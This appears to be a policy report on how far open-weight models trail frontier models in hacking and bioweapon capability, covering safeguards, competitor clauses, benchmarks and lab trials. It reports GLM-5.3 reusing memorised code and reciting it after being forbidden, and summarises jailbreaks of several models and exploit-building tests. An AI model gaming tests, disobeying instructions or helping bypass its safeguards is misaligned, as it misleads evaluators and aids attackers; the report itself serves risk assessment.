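Monitoring has not deterred everyone. Two of Saxe's own examples of AI-assisted hacking, a criminal operation and a large espionage campaign, used Claude, and Anthropic documented both. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes a September revelation that someone had used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons.

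Such cases are weak evidence about which kind of model criminals prefer. Anthropic can report misuse of Claude because it keeps records. Z.ai would have no record if someone misused a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 in the same way, and the victim might never learn which model the attacker used. The known cases will therefore over-represent closed models.

Closed models' refusals and filters also fail. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. xAI and Google can fix these weaknesses for every user. *Guardrails Under Test*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that in a pilot benchmark, almost a third of AI models' responses to requests for help preparing terrorist acts gave meaningful help. The leader's safeguards probably stop fewer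 than 95 of 100 determined attackers, and if so, a follower without safeguards adds less risk than in the invented example.

There is some evidence about whether attackers have moved to unmonitored models. Axios reported that in the summer of 2026, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This is only one case, and open-source agents can run on closed models, so the attacker may not have used an unmonitored one. A reader who commented on Saxe's essay was surprised that malicious users had not taken up DeepSeek's V4 models as widely as Anthropic's coding tool, since V4 already seemed very capable. The reader guessed that large models are still hard to run, and that renting them from another company brings the monitoring back. If so, unmonitored models are less attractive to attackers than the calculation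 above suggests, at least until smaller models are good enough.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. One observer they quoted took this as a sign that risk management for open-weight models in China was becoming more sophisticated.

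Then Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. A downloaded copy includes only one of the protections Z.ai listed, the trained refusals. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model.

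Two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months. In the invented example, an unguarded follower raises the expected number of attacks from 0.05 a year to one a year, so a two-week delay prevents about 0.04 attacks, out of roughly 2.5 over three years. The delay helps more if the partners use it to find and repair serious flaws. Fasano and colleagues tested the refusals after the two weeks were over, and simple techniques still got past them most of the time.

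### How one developer's weak safeguards can weaken another's

A follower's weak safeguards can also give the leader a reason to relax its own. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to a model's risk relative to competitors' models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba were not among the thirteen organisations.

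Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version added a broader exception, which was still there in May 2025. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

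OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, has stricter conditions. To adjust its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

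Both clauses require only that the other model be above the same threshold, not that it be as capable as the company's own. A company could therefore cite a follower that has just crossed the threshold as a reason to relax the safeguards on a leading model that is far beyond it. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out if the company applies it carefully. Anthropic's clause relied on the judgement that its own contribution would be small, which is much less plausible for a far more capable model.

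Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is narrower. It allows lower security against theft of a model's weights if the model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon consider competitors earlier, when they assess whether a model is dangerous. They ask how much help the model gives beyond the tools people already have, and Microsoft explicitly counts open-weight models among those tools. Under such a rule, an already available follower can prevent a new model from counting as dangerous at all.

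The companies' reasoning has some merit, because another refusal prevents little if a poisoner can already get the same help elsewhere, and safeguards cost money and turn away honest users. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable but object that a company can rarely establish that the conditions hold. It would have to know a competitor's capabilities and safeguards, and it can be uncertain even about its own. Anthropic, for example, introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model had definitely crossed the relevant threshold.

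An attacker may also not know that the follower model can help, or may find it too hard to run. If a better-known company then lowers its safeguards, this attacker gets help they didn't have before. The companies' reasoning is even weaker for loss of control. If one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, adding a second with an independent 1% chance roughly doubles the total risk.

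Williams and colleagues worry most about several companies reasoning this way. One developer with poor safeguards could set the standard for the whole industry, as each competitor weakens its own safeguards to avoid a disadvantage. They compare this to an airline arguing to a regulator that it can be less safe because a competitor has had more deaths. Courts might not accept the argument either. If a miner works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause the disease, each mine's owner can say that the miner would have fallen ill anyway, yet some legal systems would hold every owner liable.

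Since February 2026, Anthropic has treated competitors' conduct as part of its basic reasoning rather than as an exception, and OpenAI's rewrite of its framework may change its clause on competitors too. So far there is no clear sign that weakly guarded followers have led Anthropic to lower its protections. In late September, more than three months after the release of GLM-5.2, the simple attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 still failed against Claude.

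## Cyberattack: what follower models can do

Weak safeguards matter only if the model behind them can do serious harm. This is easier to check for cyberattack than for most dangers, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network, or a copy of real software, without hurting anyone. Government institutes, security companies and the models' developers ran many such tests in 2026, most of which made the attacker's job easier than it would be in reality.

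### What the tests measure

Most attacks start from a flaw in software. An exploit is a working attack that uses such a flaw. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any program on the victim's computer, which specialists call arbitrary code execution.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each of which checks a single skill, such as finding flaws, attacking websites or breaking encryption. The institute grades the tasks by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 an expert with more than ten. A model gets five attempts at each task. A high score shows that the model has many of the skills an attack requires, but not that it can combine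 them over many hours.

The other kind of test is a simulated network. The best known, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines, and a model must complete 32 steps to take it over. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers have left a route through it. Nobody defends the network, it has no security software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

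ExploitBench, the Chrome benchmark on which GLM-5.2 never refused, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and tests whether models can build exploits. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the browser's JavaScript software. The model is given the fix for each flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Its score is the share of 16 milestones that it reaches, from crashing the software to arbitrary code execution, so a model can score 30% without completing a single exploit. Models also get credit for reaching a milestone through a flaw other than the intended one. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the share of milestones that models reached through the intended flaw ranged from 36.4% to 83.1%. An attacker could use any flaw that worked, but the score is a weaker measure than it seems of whether a model can exploit a *particular* flaw.

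Developers also cite two other benchmarks in their announcements. In CyberGym, a model has to find flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering an error, but it doesn't have to build an exploit. ExploitGym has 869 tasks in which a model builds exploits for ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel.

### July 2026: four to seven months behind

UK AISI published its first estimate of the lag in July. GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In the institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

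These figures describe the best follower at the time. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but it did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier for hacking.

UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it could not sustain a long plan. An inability to sustain a plan would protect victims less than a missing skill, because a human attacker could help the model continue.

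The followers were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so a criminal could run V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but the institute ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

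UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether followers would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI's ExploitBench scores, published the same month, show the size of that jump: 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

### Kimi K3: no full exploits, but one complete network attack

In the joint July test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. Even allowing for bad luck, zero out of 41 suggests a true success rate below about 7%.

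Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had already done this, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. But that lead was recent, as GPT-5.5 had succeeded in only two of ten attempts in the spring, according to Digital Today.

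The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone told it to and gave it initial access. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is one in ten, an attacker who made 22 separate attempts would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. Failed attempts have no consequences in the simulation, but in a real company any of them might alert the security staff.

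A model that can't complete one exploit on ExploitBench could still take over a network, because the software in a badly run company can be much easier to break into than the inside of a modern browser, which Google's engineers have spent years hardening.

### August: GLM-5.3

Three weeks after the Kimi K3 results, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Its model page, *GLM-5.3*, says the company built it by further training GLM-5.2, without training a new base model. The reported ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in two months. Z.ai says the model's cyber skills developed faster than it expected. If a follower can improve this much without an expensive new base model, the leaders' advantage in computing power gives less protection than one might hope.

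On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 is best described as tied with the leading models. It had the highest score in Z.ai's table, 84.5%, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's entry (which Z.ai labels Fable 5 and KrASIA calls Mythos 5) and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But with 1,507 tasks and one run each, chance alone could move a score by about a percentage point, so the result doesn't show that a follower has taken the lead. All eight models scored between 77% and 85%, so CyberGym no longer separates the best models from the good ones.

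GLM-5.3 was well behind on the tests of exploit building. It solved 105 ExploitGym tasks in two hours and 130 in six hours, while the best model in Z.ai's table solved 293 in six hours. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% and the Anthropic model scored 78.0%.

Memory can also raise scores on tests that use public code. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had used code reconstructed from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Sometimes the remembered code gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already found. In a separate test, Irregular forbade the model to recite code from memory, but it repeatedly did so anyway. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered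 code too, so this isn't a reason to discount GLM-5.3's standing relative to them. But memory helps much less with a flaw that nobody has found before.

There is some evidence that GLM models can find such flaws. Axios reported at the launch that, by Z.ai's own count, the models have found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. Z.ai says these include some in Linux and in widely used VMware and Apache software.

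Outside testers broadly confirmed the improvement. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattack in September. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits. In another of Irregular's tests, with 13 attacks modelled on real incidents, GLM-5.3 completed three at least once. That was the best result the company had recorded for an open model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model still trailed the leaders. Irregular had seen similar progress in closed models starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which suggests a lag of about eight months on this test.

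### Did a follower reach the level that Anthropic withheld?

These results allow a fairly direct test of the threshold view. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected defenders. A leading developer had therefore judged a level of hacking skill too dangerous to sell to everyone. If the threshold view is right, a follower should reach the same level some months later, and anyone should then be able to use it.

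GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. But the two scores come from different set-ups.

Z.ai's method is more generous than CAISI's in at least one way. Z.ai counted a milestone if GLM-5.3 reached it in any of three "revisions" of a task, whereas CAISI reported the share of milestones reached across all its environments. Counting a success in any of three tries can raise a score a lot. A model with a 40% chance of reaching a milestone on each of three independent tries will reach it at least once 78% of the time. The true effect is smaller because real tries are not independent, and a model that fails once will often fail again for the same reason.

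The software around the models also differed. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while CAISI used a simple agent program and its own rebuilt version of the benchmark. Either setup could raise or lower a model's score. Both testers allowed 300 rounds per task. CAISI switched off Anthropic's filters for Mythos Preview, so they did not lower its score.

Three older models have scores from both sources, which gives a rough idea of how much the set-up matters.

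| ExploitBench score | Government testers | Z.ai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% (CAISI), 24% (UK AISI and CAISI) | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 32% (UK AISI and CAISI) | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% (CAISI) | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% (CAISI) | – |

CAISI's July scores for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are two to three points lower than Z.ai's. Reducing GLM-5.3's score in the same proportion gives about 48% to 52%. That would put it somewhat below Mythos Preview and well above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Anthropic and OpenAI were already selling to the public.

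The correction could be too small. Z.ai's notes describe the ExploitBench set-up only for GLM-5.3, and the company may have taken the other models' scores from elsewhere. If so, pooling might have raised only GLM-5.3's score, and the comparison with older models would not reveal that increase.

Giving both models the same test allows a better comparison, and Anthropic did this in September. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a replication by CAISI or UK AISI would be stronger evidence. Still, the result agrees with what the corrected ExploitBench scores suggest.

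The threshold view's prediction came roughly true for exploit building. Less than five months after the April announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was about as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld. GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos Preview at other tasks. This also doesn't show that this level of skill is a danger threshold for catastrophe, because Anthropic withheld its model as a precaution, before anyone could know what criminals would do with such a model.

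### Why the estimates of the lag differ

In October, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's cyber index, a longer lag than the comparison with Mythos Preview implies. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so by that measure it matched the frontier of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

| Test | Follower | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow tasks (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
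| The Last Ones (UK AISI) | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Exploit attempts (Anthropic, in Blanco) | GLM-5.3 | under 5 months |
| Cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Multi-stage attacks (Irregular, in Pogorelec) | GLM-5.3 | about 8 months |

The lag was longer in both tests that required a model to carry out a whole attack. Two tests are weak evidence for a general rule, but the longer lag would make sense if followers learn individual skills sooner than they learn to combine them. A real attack requires both, though a person can do some of the planning.

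A newer follower, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, may already have shortened the lag. According to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), early benchmark figures suggest that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

### An attack on real browsers

Ament and colleagues also ran the most realistic of these tests, in which GLM-5.3 built its Firefox attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. They wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

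The attack succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. For the most recent versions, the published fixes were not enough, and the attack also relied on a second, undisclosed flaw. The researchers reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

The price of about $1,000 per version excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic environment and running early trials. A small-time criminal would struggle to pay that, but a well-funded group could. Once the page exists, the same exploit works on every visitor who has that version, so the cost per victim can be tiny.

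The researchers spent about $100,000 more on similar attacks against Chrome, and GLM-5.3 failed. This is a useful check on ExploitBench, which tests models only on flaws from one component of Chrome. A model can reach half the milestones when given a known flaw in that component and still be unable to break into the finished browser. The researchers caution that the attacks might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

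Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview did similar work, turning 8 of 18 Firefox fixes into exploits that ran the attacker's code. The model also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The Firefox results do not show which of the two models is better, because Epoch AI's researchers counted successes per browser version, where one usable fix is enough, while Anthropic counted them per fix. Running code on a victim's computer is also a more serious result than reading a file. Ament and colleagues did not test whether open-weight models could repeat the Windows attacks.

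### Attacks outside the laboratory

There are few public reports of people using follower models in real attacks. Even the automated attack on Taiwan's government may not have involved a follower. In August, Axios reported the security company Dream's finding about the attack in a single sentence that did not name the model or describe any damage.

Other reports show hackers' interest in follower models but don't describe attacks. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. Some had got it to explain how to bypass its own limits.

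The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. According to Blanco, Lambert concluded that this weakens the case for banning open models. OpenAI's own agents carried out the year's best-known AI break-in, at Hugging Face.

None of these cases comes near a catastrophe, or even OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The attack on Taiwan's government may have been harmful, but the published account doesn't establish that it was.

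The lack of public reports tracing serious attacks to GLM-5.3 between late August and 6 October is decent evidence against many such attacks, but weak evidence against a few. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that criminals carried out one serious attack a month with the model, and that investigators publicly traced one in four to it. The chance of hearing about none in that period would still be about 73%. With ten such attacks a month, it would fall to about 4%. The lack of reports is even weaker evidence if criminals need months to set up new tools, or if investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

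### Whether the hardest skills stay with the leaders

Sceptics also point out that followers do worst at the most dangerous tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat, and cites Kimi K3's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution on any ExploitBench task. But it also reports an August warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably make the threat grow much faster.

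The Kimi K3 result was a poor guide to what followers could soon do. Kimi K3, the best follower in July, could not finish the hardest exploits. GLM-5.3 appeared three weeks later and, in Anthropic's tests, finished them almost as often as Mythos Preview.

The sceptics are right that the leaders have also improved. By August 2026 the best closed models scored more than 20 points above GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and solved over twice as many ExploitGym tasks. If a catastrophic attack needs skills that only those models have, GLM-5.3 is below the danger threshold, and a person who downloads it can cause only lesser harm. On the threshold view, however, this would protect people only until a follower caught up with those models, which would happen in February or March 2027 with a lag of six to seven months.

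Saxe doubts that the hardest skills matter so much, arguing that no single difficult task holds back most of the criminal economy and that a private AI agent could help with many ordinary tasks at once. A criminal could manage a team of these agents as they broke into networks and spread through them, checking on their progress only occasionally. A follower model several months behind the frontier might be good enough for that. But this argument is about the number of attacks, and a large number of thefts and ransom demands is not necessarily a catastrophe.

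An attack on power or water supplies could do far more damage, and public tests provide little evidence about it. According to Digital Today, no model had broken through "Cooling Tower", UK AISI's simulated industrial control system, when the institute tested GPT-5.5 in the spring. That result predates GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the closed models that led in August.

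## Biological weapons: what follower models can do

Defences against a pandemic are mostly physical and take much longer to deploy than a fix for a software flaw, which a company can often send to every user within days. Scientists have to develop a vaccine or treatment, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to reach billions of people. COVID-19 vaccines came exceptionally fast, yet mass vaccination began only about a year after the outbreak. During a delay like that, a pathogen would keep spreading with no further effort from whoever released it.

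Biology is therefore the strongest candidate for a fixed danger threshold. A known pathogen stays the same when someone builds a better model, and that model may do little to help defenders speed up factories or clinical trials.

Even here the threshold can move. Governments could raise it, for example by making companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* raises the possibility of automated laboratory work, which could lower the threshold. If machines took over the manual steps, a model that is fairly harmless today because its users lack practical skill could become dangerous with no change to its weights.

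Experts pose a somewhat different risk, which follows the frontier more closely. GovAI points out that AI agents let experts test and refine far more designs than before, and someone trying to make something new gains from every improvement in the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic tests for the two cases separately. Followers matter most for the lower of its two thresholds, because far more people have a basic scientific education than could run an advanced weapons programme.

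### When the leaders took precautions

Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the lower threshold. By December 2025, OpenAI was treating even a coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as High in biology, "like other recent models". Neither decision shows that a model could take a novice all the way to a weapon, because a company that acts as soon as it can no longer rule out the danger will usually act before the danger is real.

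Test scores have kept rising since then. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, examined GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. No human expert who had taken the test scored as high, although experts usually answered only some of the questions. The next model in the series scored higher than any earlier one on three of four knowledge tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

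### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. It was a follower model because OpenAI, a leading developer, already had stronger closed models. Before publishing the weights, the company tried to find out how dangerous malicious users could make the model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the method.

Testing the model as released would have revealed little about this, because anyone with the weights can train it further. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained the model as an attacker might, which they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats, let the model browse the web and trained it to do the tasks as well as possible. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges. They then made two comparisons.

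The first test measured absolute risk. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold, which implied that gpt-oss was below the threshold too, even at its worst. The second test measured marginal risk. Gpt-oss might have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance them. Both results contributed to the decision to publish.

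The absolute test is only as reliable as OpenAI's judgement that o3 did not meet its definition of High. That judgement was open to dispute, because o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI evidently thought a model could outscore most experts on such questions and still not give a novice enough help to meet the definition.

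The marginal test is vulnerable to the problem Williams and colleagues describe, in which small increases add up. If each new open-weight model were 10% more useful to an attacker than the last, the usefulness would double after seven or eight releases.

An open-weight model's worst-case capabilities can also increase after its release. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that software built around a model, which gives it tools and organises its work, can raise its performance considerably without changing the weights. At the end of 2024, the best such software raised average success on a programming benchmark by almost 40%. OpenAI could test gpt-oss only with the tools and training methods of August 2025, but downloaded copies will still be around when better tools and methods exist.

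### What is known about later followers

Chinese researchers had raised a similar concern a few weeks before gpt-oss came out. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, where yellow means a model needs stronger protections. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 was also based on being unable to rule out a danger, which is weaker than demonstrating one.

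The best-studied later follower is GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. It was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, according to a SaferAI evaluation described by The Next Web. CAISI put its overall capabilities at about the level of GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. By then, OpenAI was treating its recent models as High in biology.

OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss would therefore be hard to repeat for GLM-5.2. The argument required a closed model that was stronger than the follower but still below the threshold, and the closed model most similar to GLM-5.2 overall probably already counted as High. A marginal test might have cleared GLM-5.2 if other open-weight models were nearly as good at biology. Z.ai published no safety framework for the model, so outsiders can't tell what threshold, if any, the company applied.

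UK AISI's trends report, citing outside data, puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. Claude Opus 4 was released in May 2025, so this gap also suggests that open-weight models caught up with it between September 2025 and January 2026. People can probably now download models as capable in biology as the one that first led Anthropic to tighten its safeguards.

There is less evidence about followers' abilities in biology than in hacking. CAISI's biology questions tested GLM-5.2's safeguards rather than its knowledge, and UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 focused on cyber skills. A follower that matches a leader overall may still be weaker in biology, as Kimi K3 was in advanced mathematics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, expects data shortages to widen the gap between open and proprietary biological AI (*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, 2026).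 A wider gap would hold followers back most in research on new threats, because the science of known threats is already largely published.

SecureBio now publishes its scores for models from nine companies and combines them into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. If the index covers enough followers, researchers will be able to estimate their lag in biology directly instead of inferring it from their lag in general ability.

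The leaders' safeguards also matter more here than elsewhere, since biology is one of the areas they defend best. UK AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, but doing so has become harder. One leading system took an expert 10 minutes to break. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new method of attack, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. If the people who most need a model's help are also the least able to get past such safeguards, a weakly guarded follower adds more risk in biology than it would if everyone could easily bypass the leader's safeguards.

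### Written tests and laboratory trials

All of this assumes that a model with high scores gives real help. Researchers have measured uplift in two ways, and the results differ greatly.

One way to measure how much AI helps novices is to have them answer difficult questions with and without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with AI had about four times the odds of a correct answer, and their average accuracy rose from roughly 5% to over 17%. When UK AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible ones.

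The other way is to test people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, run for the nonprofit Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.

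Participants received only basic safety training. Three core tasks represented the main laboratory stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written questions, average (*LLM Novice Uplift*) | about 5% | over 17% |
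| Virology Capabilities Test (*LLM Novice Uplift*) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Growing cells successfully (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completing all three core tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows that five people finished without AI and four finished with it. Numbers this small are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It gives good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but little evidence against a smaller benefit.

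There were signs of such a benefit. The AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, which is a modest effect, and the 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes no effect.

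### Why written tests may overstate the danger

Experts write test questions in precise technical terms, but a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. During the trial, models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used AI requested their materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

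Some tests also set problems that a real attacker would not face. In one widely used benchmark, the model has to spot errors that the designers inserted into published laboratory instructions. Epoch AI objects that an attacker could look up the correct version. Epoch considers the Virology Capabilities Test more relevant because it tests practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out. But having a written answer is not the same as being able to carry out the work. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because a video shows how to perform a technique.

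The trial could have understated what AI can do for a determined person. Four in ten participants in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and all of them had only four hours of training in using AI and were not allowed to study the subject at home. A real attacker could practise for a year. The trial could also have overstated the effect, because Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and split the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to arrange everything alone without attracting attention. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects.

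UK AISI's researchers rate AI's practical value more highly than Hong and colleagues do. They report that novices with AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in the institute's internal studies, and that those who used it most were the most likely to succeed. But keener participants may both use AI more and work harder, and the report gives no success rates for a comparison group. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded in growing cells.

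Trained biologists may gain more than novices, because they can recognise a bad answer. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 on written plans with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. If trained people need less help to become dangerous, a less capable model is enough to provide it, and followers reach that level sooner. However, there are far fewer trained biologists than novices, and some could do harm without AI. Almost all the laboratory evidence concerns novices, so the size of this risk is largely unknown.

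### Why a null result dates quickly

The trial began in late June 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was running. The best models available at its start, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, are now well behind the frontier, and probably behind the best open-weight models too. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, and it is no longer a good estimate of the worst that follower models could do either.

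Better models can fix some of the problems that held participants back. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 outscored the median expert on SecureBio's computer-based biology tasks, which include the kind of DNA design that the 2025 models often got wrong. Poor manual skill is harder to fix with a better model, and NTI still described physical laboratory work as a significant constraint in May 2026.

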